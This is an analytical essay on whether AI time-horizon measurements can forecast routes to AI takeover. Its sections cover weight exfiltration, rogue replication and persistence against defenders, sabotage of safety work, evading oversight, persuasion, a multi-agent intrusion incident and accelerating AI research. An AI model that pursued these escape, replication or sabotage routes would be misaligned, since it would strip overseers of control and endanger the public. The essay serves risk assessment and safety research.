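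The number of agents probably mattered too. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. A time horizon describes how one agent does on one assigned task. Hundreds of agents can try different approaches and share what they find, and only one has to get in. Agents that choose their own target can also look for a weak one, while a range gives them a single network and a fixed goal. For both reasons, a group of agents could carry out a longer attack than any of them could finish alone.

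The incident shows that failing a difficult cyber range is poor evidence that a model can't break into a real company. But one incident isn't enough to estimate a success rate, so it can't confirm or correct any of the measured time horizons.

Human help also lets models with short horizons take part in long attacks. In a later update, Peters describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At the time, the best models had hacking horizons of perhaps two or three hours on Lyptus's trend. People could make up for that by choosing targets and stepping in at important decisions, so the model never had to run a long operation by itself. A misaligned model acting alone would not have that help, so a model's own horizon matters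 more for misalignment risk than for misuse.

### The hacking horizon in *AI 2027*

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, defines the scenario's own measure, the hacking horizon. An AI has a hacking horizon of T if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top professional team of five people time T. The AI gets up to ten submissions and may cost no more than the team would.

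An hour on this scale can represent much more work than an hour on Lyptus's or AISI's. It is an hour of work by a team of five people who are among the best in the world. Dean's scale also refers to real hacking tasks, which he considers harder than contest problems because their goals are vaguer and they may have no solution. He assumes that a team would typically try about five approaches before one worked. A model that solved every CyBench problem, including one that took the fastest team 25 hours, would therefore have a hacking horizon of five hours.

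The budget rule works in the other direction. At an assumed $100 per hour each, five people working for five hours cost $2,500. At the price of the Zero Energy runs, that would buy more than a billion tokens, over 400 times AISI's limit. These differences don't cancel out in any known way, so a measured horizon can't be reliably converted into Dean's.

The growth rates are easier to compare. Dean projected that the leading company's best model would have a hacking horizon of 50 minutes in December 2025 and five hours in December 2026, a doubling every 4.6 months. AISI later estimated 4.7 months. Dean also projected a CyBench score of 80% for the end of 2025, which is close to the score of about 82% that Peters cites for Claude Opus 4.5 on part of the benchmark, with a single attempt per task.

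Growth in the scenario then speeds up sharply, with the hacking horizon doubling every five or six weeks to reach 400 hours in August 2027. It speeds up because Dean assumes that AI will greatly accelerate AI research and that hacking ability will rise with it. No measurement of hacking so far shows growth that fast.

The difference affects how soon a model could escape from its developer's servers. Dean polled ten participants at a security workshop, and their answers implied that an AI would need a hacking horizon of roughly 3,000 hours to copy itself out of a well-protected data centre. In the scenario, the leading company's model reaches that horizon around October 2027. A horizon that started at the projected five hours in December 2026 and doubled every 4.7 months would reach 3,000 hours in the middle of 2030.

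## What each route to takeover or disempowerment requires

Dean's estimate of 3,000 hours covers one step on one route. Most other steps a misaligned AI might need have no estimate in human time. Evaluators have nevertheless used METR's software horizon to judge the risk of takeover, and METR chose its tasks partly for that purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early set of 86 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity, general research and computer use. METR intended them as prerequisites for AI that spreads itself or speeds up machine-learning research, so a model that failed them would probably be incapable of either.

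A route's governing domain is the one whose time horizon determines when the route becomes feasible. How much we can conclude about the route from a time horizon depends on whether that horizon was measured in the governing domain.

### METR's argument from a short horizon

In August 2025, METR used time horizons to argue that OpenAI's GPT-5 posed low risk, and that November it did the same for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the second assessment, METR considered two precursors to takeover. One is AI R&D automation, in which AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise causes a rapid explosion in capabilities. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems can acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and can evade shutdown. METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low while AI can do neither, though it acknowledges that there may be other paths.

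GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR concluded that further incremental development was very unlikely to lead to either precursor. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later recognised that this definition was somewhat circular, because METR had assumed a limit on the capability gains it was trying to predict. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it instead asked what OpenAI might achieve in the following six months.

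GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To estimate a worst case for April 2026, METR resampled its data many times, each time calculating the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons, then projecting forward. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally good model 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give a horizon below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours would be too short for either precursor.

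Inferring low risk from a 20-hour horizon is a judgment. METR pointed out that a model with this horizon would still fail at least half its attempts at longer tasks, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. It would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about five hours. METR also expects agents to do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. Agents that could do many hour-long coding tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

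METR had little data near 20 hours. Most of the tasks behind its original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November. METR also calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best model on every task. That horizon was about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours without some possibly faulty tasks, so the suite might not have been able to measure a 20-hour horizon.

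The argument could work only while horizons stayed below 20 hours, and they soon exceeded that. In March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. This exceeded METR's worst case for April, although METR had calculated that worst case for OpenAI's models, on an older suite. The headline horizon is now roughly a working week, or twice the 20 hours. The longer horizon removes METR's main reason for thinking that AI can't do these things, but it doesn't show that AI now can, because METR never said that either precursor becomes likely above 20 hours.

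METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence than its earlier work. It studies the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies use their agents. When progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries, which a takeover would probably require and the software horizon does not measure.

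### AI R&D automation

This route starts when AI takes over most of the research and engineering at an AI company. The company then quickly builds much more capable models, and its staff have less time to find out whether those models are misaligned. If they are, they may be able to take power by means that no current system has. The domains involved are software, machine-learning experiments and judgment about which experiments to run.

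A software horizon is more relevant to this route than to any other, but it doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If people have to spend a fraction r of the original working time checking the AI's output, the speed-up can't exceed 1/r, however fast the AI is. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires checking to take less than 10% of the original time. METR thinks reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code probably takes longer than that, at least in some areas. If so, a tenfold speed-up would require AI that does nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight.

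The usual 50% and 80% time horizons cannot show when people could stop checking a model's work. At its 80% horizon, a model fails one task in five, and an engineer with that failure rate would still need close supervision. A 99% horizon would be more useful, but estimating one requires very large numbers of tasks and a better understanding of why models fail at easy ones.

A short software horizon is good evidence against this route because AI can't automate research if it can't do the engineering, but a long one is weaker evidence that the route is possible. The best measurement from real research is OpenAI's breakdown of its own tasks, which implies a horizon of a little over two hours. Nobody has measured a horizon for choosing research directions, partly because it can take months to learn whether a choice was good. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *KI beschleunigt ihre eigene Entwicklung* reports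 that METR's latest assessment of Anthropic found capabilities improving about twice as fast as last year, although the AI does not yet work fully autonomously.

### Sabotage

An AI agent could also sabotage work at the company that uses it, for instance by weakening a safety test or the training of a later model. Takeover could follow if the sabotage went unnoticed and left the company unable to detect or restrain a more dangerous system. METR considered sabotage in its GPT-5 assessment but mostly left it out of the next one. METR had found it increasingly hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and thought a convincing assessment might require much closer collaboration with the developer.

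METR considered whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might have tampered with the evaluation and thought sophisticated tampering unlikely, partly because the model's 80% horizon was probably no more than two hours. That is a reasonable argument about elaborate schemes, but a harmful change to a program can be a very short task. A model with a two-hour horizon could probably make a change that would take a programmer ten minutes. It is harder to know which change will still matter months later and to have the access to make it. Evading oversight is a separate capability with no agreed horizon.

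Information about access is therefore more useful than a software horizon for judging this route. OpenAI told METR that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR did not verify these statements. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that the risk of losing control depends on where people deploy a system, including its access to resources, its permissions, and the importance of whatever it is connected to. All three can change overnight while the model's horizon stays the same.

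### Rogue replication

A model that spread outside its developer's control would need money or stolen resources, computers to run on, a copy of its weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), and a way to keep running when people tried to stop it. AISI tests these abilities with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that on 11 of these, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, while two models passed 60% by summer 2025. The models did best on simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines.

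AISI reports success rates but not how long the tasks take humans, so RepliBench has no time horizon. The tasks are also simplified, and AISI warns that success on them doesn't guarantee success in the real world.

A model could obtain money through freelance programming, fraud or running a business, which draw on software, computer use and persuasion. Its time horizon in any one of these domains would be a poor measure of its ability to make money, because it can choose whatever pays best. It would be more useful to know whether the model can earn more than it costs to run. A copy that earns $30 a day and costs $20 a day to run can sustain itself on tasks that take a person a few minutes each, while a copy that can do week-long projects but finds no customers will run out of money.

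A model can get computing power by renting it or by breaking into other people's machines. Renting usually requires an account with a cloud provider, and Bengio and colleagues say that models could not reliably pass the identity checks. AISI's finding that models are good at obtaining computing power is compatible with this, because a model can do well on average and still fail at one essential step. A model that fails the checks could also pay a person to open the account. Breaking in requires hacking, a domain with measured time horizons.

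Some models are much better than others at copying weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into vulnerable machines over a network and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%, compared with 6% for Opus 4 and none for GPT-5. A copy could then repeat the process on another machine.

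This is a large improvement on one of the stages where AISI had found models weak, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were copying Qwen, an open-weight model. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to get its own weights out of its developer's data centre, the step for which Dean's poll gave roughly 3,000 hours. An open-weight model can skip that step, and one with only 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Weight theft is therefore unlikely to be the governing domain for open-weight models.

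Persistence is the least measured stage. Like driving, it has no natural end, so it is better measured by the time between failures than by the length of a completed task. Suppose each copy of an AI tries once a week to set up another, and one attempt in ten works. If defenders take 20 weeks on average to shut a copy down, each copy sets up an average of two more, and their number grows. If defenders take five weeks, the average is only 0.5, and the copies die out.

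The same model could therefore spread or disappear depending on how quickly people respond. A 10% success rate, far below the standard for a 50% horizon, might be enough for it to spread. The calculation also uses calendar time, and a horizon can't replace that because it measures human working time.

METR's November 2025 conclusion about replication depended on this stage. METR thought models would need to be much more reliable to operate while law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams were looking for them. That still seems right, but the software horizon didn't measure how far models were from being that reliable.

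METR's study of the four companies gives more direct evidence on the related danger of rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR found it plausible that agents inside the companies had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It knew of no agents, outside artificial scenarios, that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

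### Persuasion

Persuasion could help on most routes. A model might convince an engineer to give it access, recruit someone to do physical work, or turn public opinion against restrictions on AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines persuasion as the ability to influence people and change their minds.

The best evidence compares AI with skilled people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

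These results have no obvious equivalent in hours. A time horizon assumes that a skilled person can complete the task and that harder tasks take longer. The difficulty of persuasion depends mainly on who the listener is and what the persuader is asking for. Someone who already supports a charity may donate after two minutes, while an opponent may still refuse after two hours with a skilled canvasser. A better persuader may also succeed more often in the same ten minutes.

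What matters for risk also depends on whom the AI needs to persuade. It could influence an election by having short conversations with many people, even if few of them changed their minds. If one conversation in a hundred changed a vote, a million ten-minute conversations would change 10,000 votes. Winning over a particular engineer with access to a model's weights might take months of building trust, and one suspicious message could end the attempt.

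Experiments with donations or opinions are more informative about the first kind of persuasion than the second. A participant who gives a few pounds to charity risks very little, while an employee who helps a model escape could lose their job or go to prison. Researchers could measure how the effect changes as the listener has more to lose by agreeing, and whether it lasts after the listener talks to friends or hears the other side. Both measurements would be more useful for assessing risk than a time horizon for persuasion.

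### Biological attack

A biological attack requires someone to find the relevant knowledge, plan the work, obtain materials, carry out laboratory procedures and release the result. AI could help a person do this, which would be misuse. A misaligned AI acting on its own would need people or robots to do the physical work, so this route would also require persuasion, money or robotics.

AI is already strong at the parts of this route that involve reading and writing. AISI found that models had surpassed people with PhDs on open-ended biology questions and on advice about failed experiments. Models also take seconds to write detailed laboratory protocols that would take a human expert several hours. This comparison is the closest thing to a human-time measurement on this route, although AISI does not convert it into a time horizon.

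People without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol when they used AI as when they used only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio can sound larger than the change in success rate. For example, if 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% succeeded with AI.

Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete the whole series, although it seemed to get slightly further on individual tasks. Only a few people in either group completed the series, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and today's models are considerably better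 than those it tested.

AISI describes its internal studies more positively. It reports that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding doesn't show that using the model caused their success, because more motivated people may both ask more questions and work more carefully. The randomised trial is better evidence of whether using a model causes success, but it tested people who wanted help with their work. Nobody has measured how well an AI could direct people who didn't know its purpose.

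The length of a laboratory task also depends on whether waiting time counts. Suppose a harmless culture needs ten minutes of handling, three days in an incubator and another ten minutes of handling. This is a 20-minute task in working time and a 72-hour task from start to finish, a difference of more than 200 times. Neither measure is clearly right, because working time is the better guide to how many people the work needs, while calendar time determines how often they can try again.

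A faster model can't make cells grow faster. An agent can rerun a failed program within seconds, but someone whose cell culture dies has lost three days and may not know why. Retrying therefore helps much less in laboratory work than in hacking, so a short time horizon in the laboratory is a bigger obstacle than an equally short one in software.

Even a successful attack would not amount to takeover. A model runs on electricity and chips that people supply and maintain, so an AI that killed or disabled those people could destroy itself. To take over, it would need either robots that could replace them or a way to gain control by threatening an attack. METR's comparison covered robotics only in simulation. Gaining control through a threat would depend on persuading governments that the threat was real.

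### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to take it. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can put pressure on both by withholding their work or cooperation.

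As AI becomes better or cheaper at these jobs, competition pushes companies and governments to replace people, because those that keep people in charge may be slower or more expensive than their rivals. People may still have votes and property, but these institutions have less reason to respond to them. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people's influence in others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has a reason to favour them, and those companies can then use their wealth to influence politics and what people read and believe.

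The main objection is that people don't have to be economically useful to keep their rights. Children and retired people have legal protection and, in many countries, substantial public support. Owners of AI companies could be taxed like other owners, and people could use their own AI systems to represent their interests. But children and retired people live in societies that still depend on their relatives and fellow citizens. Nobody knows whether these protections would last if governments and companies needed hardly anyone. The argument is plausible, but its conclusion depends on politics at least as much as on what AI can do.

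Breadth matters more on this route than the longest horizon in any one domain. Suppose AI could do year-long projects in half of all types of work but only ten-minute tasks in the other half. Employers would still need many people, who would keep some bargaining power. If AI could instead do week-long tasks in every type of work, employers would need far fewer people. The domains where AI advances most slowly, including physical work, would therefore have the most influence on when people became dispensable.

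Bengio and colleagues estimate that general-purpose AI could perform or assist with tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. They report that actual use in the United States was much less even, ranging from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. These figures measure breadth better than METR's horizon does, but they don't distinguish an assistant that drafts letters from a system that makes decisions.

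People can also give AI control before it is good enough to be trusted with it. Approving a loan or choosing which job applicants to interview may take only minutes, so a system with a short time horizon can do it thousands of times a day, whether well or badly. AISI found that people increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets, and that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Researchers would need to track which decisions people can still reverse in practice, but no standard measure exists.

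### Official lists and developers' thresholds

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to losing control of AI, and warn that the list isn't complete:

- acting and planning autonomously
- deception
- theory of mind, meaning the ability to infer what people believe and want
- situational awareness, meaning the ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested
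- evading oversight
- persuasion
- replicating and adapting autonomously

Only the first has an established time horizon, and only for certain kinds of work. For most of the others, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to its difficulty, since a person can tell a convincing lie in a few seconds. Bengio and colleagues treat gradual disempowerment separately, as a "passive" loss of control in which society becomes too reliant on AI.

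The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also listed AI development and offensive hacking. The 2026 edition discusses both in its text but omits them from the list. Both are close to the domains with the best human-time measurements, so a reader of only the newer list could easily underestimate how much the available horizons reveal about these risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both capabilities and adds the ability to earn or seize money and computing power.

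The Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, both from 2026, conclude that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control. The Singapore Consensus cites the Safety Report for this conclusion, so the two are not independent. Experts disagree about which combination of capabilities would be enough, so the conclusion doesn't come from comparing models with an agreed threshold.

AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for particular domains, but mostly define them by the effects an AI could have. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. One way for AI to reach its highest self-improvement threshold is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. In that version, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks,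 while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 came closest to using a time horizon. It set a checkpoint for further testing when a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development is based on effects rather than task length. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

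When a threshold is defined by an effect, developers don't have to work out how dangerous a given time horizon is, but they may find out that they have crossed the threshold only after the effect has begun. A time horizon can give earlier warning if it is measured in the right domain. None of these frameworks has a threshold for gradual disempowerment, which would result from many systems and many decisions to use them.

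### Routes, domains and measurements

Software, hacking and computer use are the main skills on these routes with measured horizons. Every route also depends on something without one.

| Route or step | Domains | Best available measurement | What is unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D automation | Software, machine learning, research judgment | Headline horizon of roughly a working week; a little over two hours on OpenAI's own tasks | A horizon for choosing research directions |
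| Sabotage | Software, knowledge of the company's systems | Software horizon, but access matters more | Ability to choose changes that do lasting damage |
| Replication: money | Software, computer use, persuasion | AISI success rates, without human times | Whether a model can earn more than it costs to run |
| Replication: computing power | Computer use, hacking | Hacking horizon of 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 with a limited budget; AISI success rates | Reliability at passing real identity checks |
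| Replication: copying weights | Hacking, software | 81% success at copying an open-weight model in tests by Air and colleagues; Dean's estimate of 3,000 hours for escaping a data centre | Success against a developer's real defences |
| Replication: persistence | Hacking, planning against opponents | METR's judgment that agents could not protect a large rogue deployment | How long copies survive while people search for them |
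| Persuasion | Conversation, understanding people | Comparisons with debate champions and canvassers, with no useful horizon | Effects when the listener has a lot to lose |
| Biological attack | Biology, laboratory work, persuasion or robotics | Protocols that take an expert several hours; a randomised trial of 153 novices | How well AI can direct physical work by others |
| Gradual disempowerment | Most paid work and public administration | Job exposure and adoption figures | Which decisions people can still reverse |

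## The case that AI research is the domain that matters most

AI R&D automation could bring all the other routes forward, because AI research is what makes AI better at everything else. The argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most of the work that produces new AI systems.
2. AI research speeds up, so models improve faster.
3. Domains where AI lags catch up soon afterwards, because gaps that would have taken years to close now take months.
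4. The date when AI can do AI research therefore largely determines when every other route opens.

The AI Futures Project built *AI 2027* on this argument. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then research at the leading company, then surpasses people at nearly everything, all within about a year. The sudden rise in hacking ability that Dean projects for 2027 follows from the same assumption.

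In early 2025, computer use was about 23 months behind software at ordinary rates of progress. A tenfold speed-up in progress would reduce that lag to about ten weeks. A forecaster who expected such a speed-up in every domain could ignore the lagging ones and watch only AI research.

People often call this process recursive self-improvement, but the term has two meanings. OpenAI defines it as AI accelerating the development of future AI systems, which has already begun. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it to mean an AI system designing and building its successor without human involvement, which no developer claims to have achieved.

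Whether the process would keep accelerating by itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss this in one of METR's *Notes*. Economists often summarise it with an elasticity, r. Suppose that efficiency grows in proportion to total past research effort raised to the power r, and that AI which is twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same computers. Then

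time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^((1 − r)/r)

If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer, so progress slows after the initial burst. This model assumes that research needs only thinking. Real research also needs experiments, which use the same limited supply of computers.

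### The horizon an automated coder would need

An automated coder is an AI system that could take over an AI company's programming. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the original *AI 2027* forecast was that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. The AI Futures Project has since updated its forecasts. Naam credits the forecasters with recognising that AI might do much worse on real work than on benchmark tasks of the same length. That possibility is a good reason to require an automated coder to have a time horizon far longer than most programming jobs.

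The time horizon required for an automated coder affects its arrival date less than one might expect. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a working month around the start of 2028 and a working year in spring 2029. Making the requirement twelve times longer would therefore delay the automated coder by only about 14 months.

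Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research differ by years. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the AI Futures Project's model to eight parameters and got 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032.

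The second step may not require an automated coder. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. People who work with AI can speed up research while the AI still fails at most long tasks, and METR later concluded that this had happened at Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

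On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It based the estimate on a study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, which used benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and spending, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

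The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

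METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. It gives two main reasons. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out an obvious alternative explanation, and interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Infobae reports that METR puts AI's share at about 80%, with wide uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic's progress would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

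In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported much larger gains, with users of the company's best internal model estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The two figures can also both be right, because if AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, their total output only doubles.

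Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He argues that, if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, his result applies to individual researchers, and a company's progress also depends on how many experiments it can run.

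Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, but he accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

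### Could higher spending explain the acceleration?

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI. It is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on researchers, data and the computers that run experiments. METR had data on several of these inputs, but the redactions make it hard to judge how well it separated their effects from AI's.

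Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that is behind can adopt methods that others have proved, so it could progress twice as fast without the best AI in the world improving any faster.

OpenAI's figures show a smaller acceleration. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024 is 14 points a year. That would be an increase of only 17%, although the two estimates use different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods.

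Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees a steep acceleration in 2026 in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. He also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

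METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more exceptional than it is. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved more on those than on research. AI has probably sped up work at Anthropic, but the public evidence that progress accelerated is much stronger than the evidence about why.

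### AI research is several domains

AI agents are much better at some kinds of work in an AI company's research than at others. The table combines OpenAI's figures for individual tasks with its rates for broader categories of work, as reported by iXBT and in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Work at OpenAI | Success without human help |
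|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Suppose a project requires an agent to build a training environment, launch a run and monitor it. If the steps succeeded or failed independently, an unaided agent would complete all three only about 8% of the time. A person who fixes the agent's mistakes in the first two steps could still save a lot of work by using it.

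People also still make most of the decisions about what to try. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August. That fits the models' poor results on the judgment tasks in METR's November suite.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

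This is a small change over two months, based on what researchers remember. It is also hard to credit an idea to one participant in a conversation. But the change suggests that judgment can improve without agents first becoming reliable at everything else. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Pachocki thinks AI could make a sudden contribution to pretraining algorithms, as it did in mathematics. OpenAI gave its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and they began producing groundbreaking results after an upgrade that improved their ability to predict text. He thinks a similar wave of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, partly because deep learning researchers have overlooked simple ideas for years.

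Pachocki acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. An AI can check a proof by reasoning, but it may need an expensive training run to find out whether an algorithm works. If he is right about sudden progress, though, we would get little warning of it from a horizon averaged over all research tasks, because an AI could discover a much better way to train its successor while it was still bad at writing inference code.

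### Measuring research in dollars

Time horizons do not include the cost of experiments, so METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The contest is useful because the work resembles real pretraining research and its history gives some idea of how much human effort each improvement took.

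METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six AI models on the problem, starting from a record set in March 2026, and counted the cost of both the agents and their experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 improved training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

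The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which would pay for 20 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage. Over its whole history, the speedrun has improved 33-fold, equivalent to about 350 successive improvements of 1%, so the agents' contributions were small. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the best models' changes good enough to include.

Running an agent again does not solve this problem if the agent can only find certain kinds of improvement. It finds the easy ones quickly, then makes less and less progress per dollar. A person is slower at first but can keep finding new kinds of improvement. METR found the same pattern in earlier benchmarks, with agents ahead on small budgets and people ahead on large ones.

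Redwood Research's estimate of costs is more favourable, with models completing tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. The two findings can both be true because Redwood compares the cost of doing tasks that models can already manage, while METR asks how far an agent can improve something that people have already optimised. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most of METR's runs, so cheaper AI labour alone would not have reduced the total much.

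METR says its speedrun setup was probably inefficient, though it doubts that a better one would have raised the maximum improvement much. It tested only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do far better than either alone. The models it tested also predate GPT-6 Astra. If a later model matched or beat people at every budget on a wide range of such problems, it would have no expenditure horizon, and METR says AI R&D would then count as automated under many definitions.

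### Naam's comparison with real work

Naam thinks forecasters should rely on AI companies' internal results instead of benchmark extrapolations. He found 41- and 33-fold gaps between benchmark-based estimates and real tasks at Google and OpenAI, and he calculates that the original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too high.

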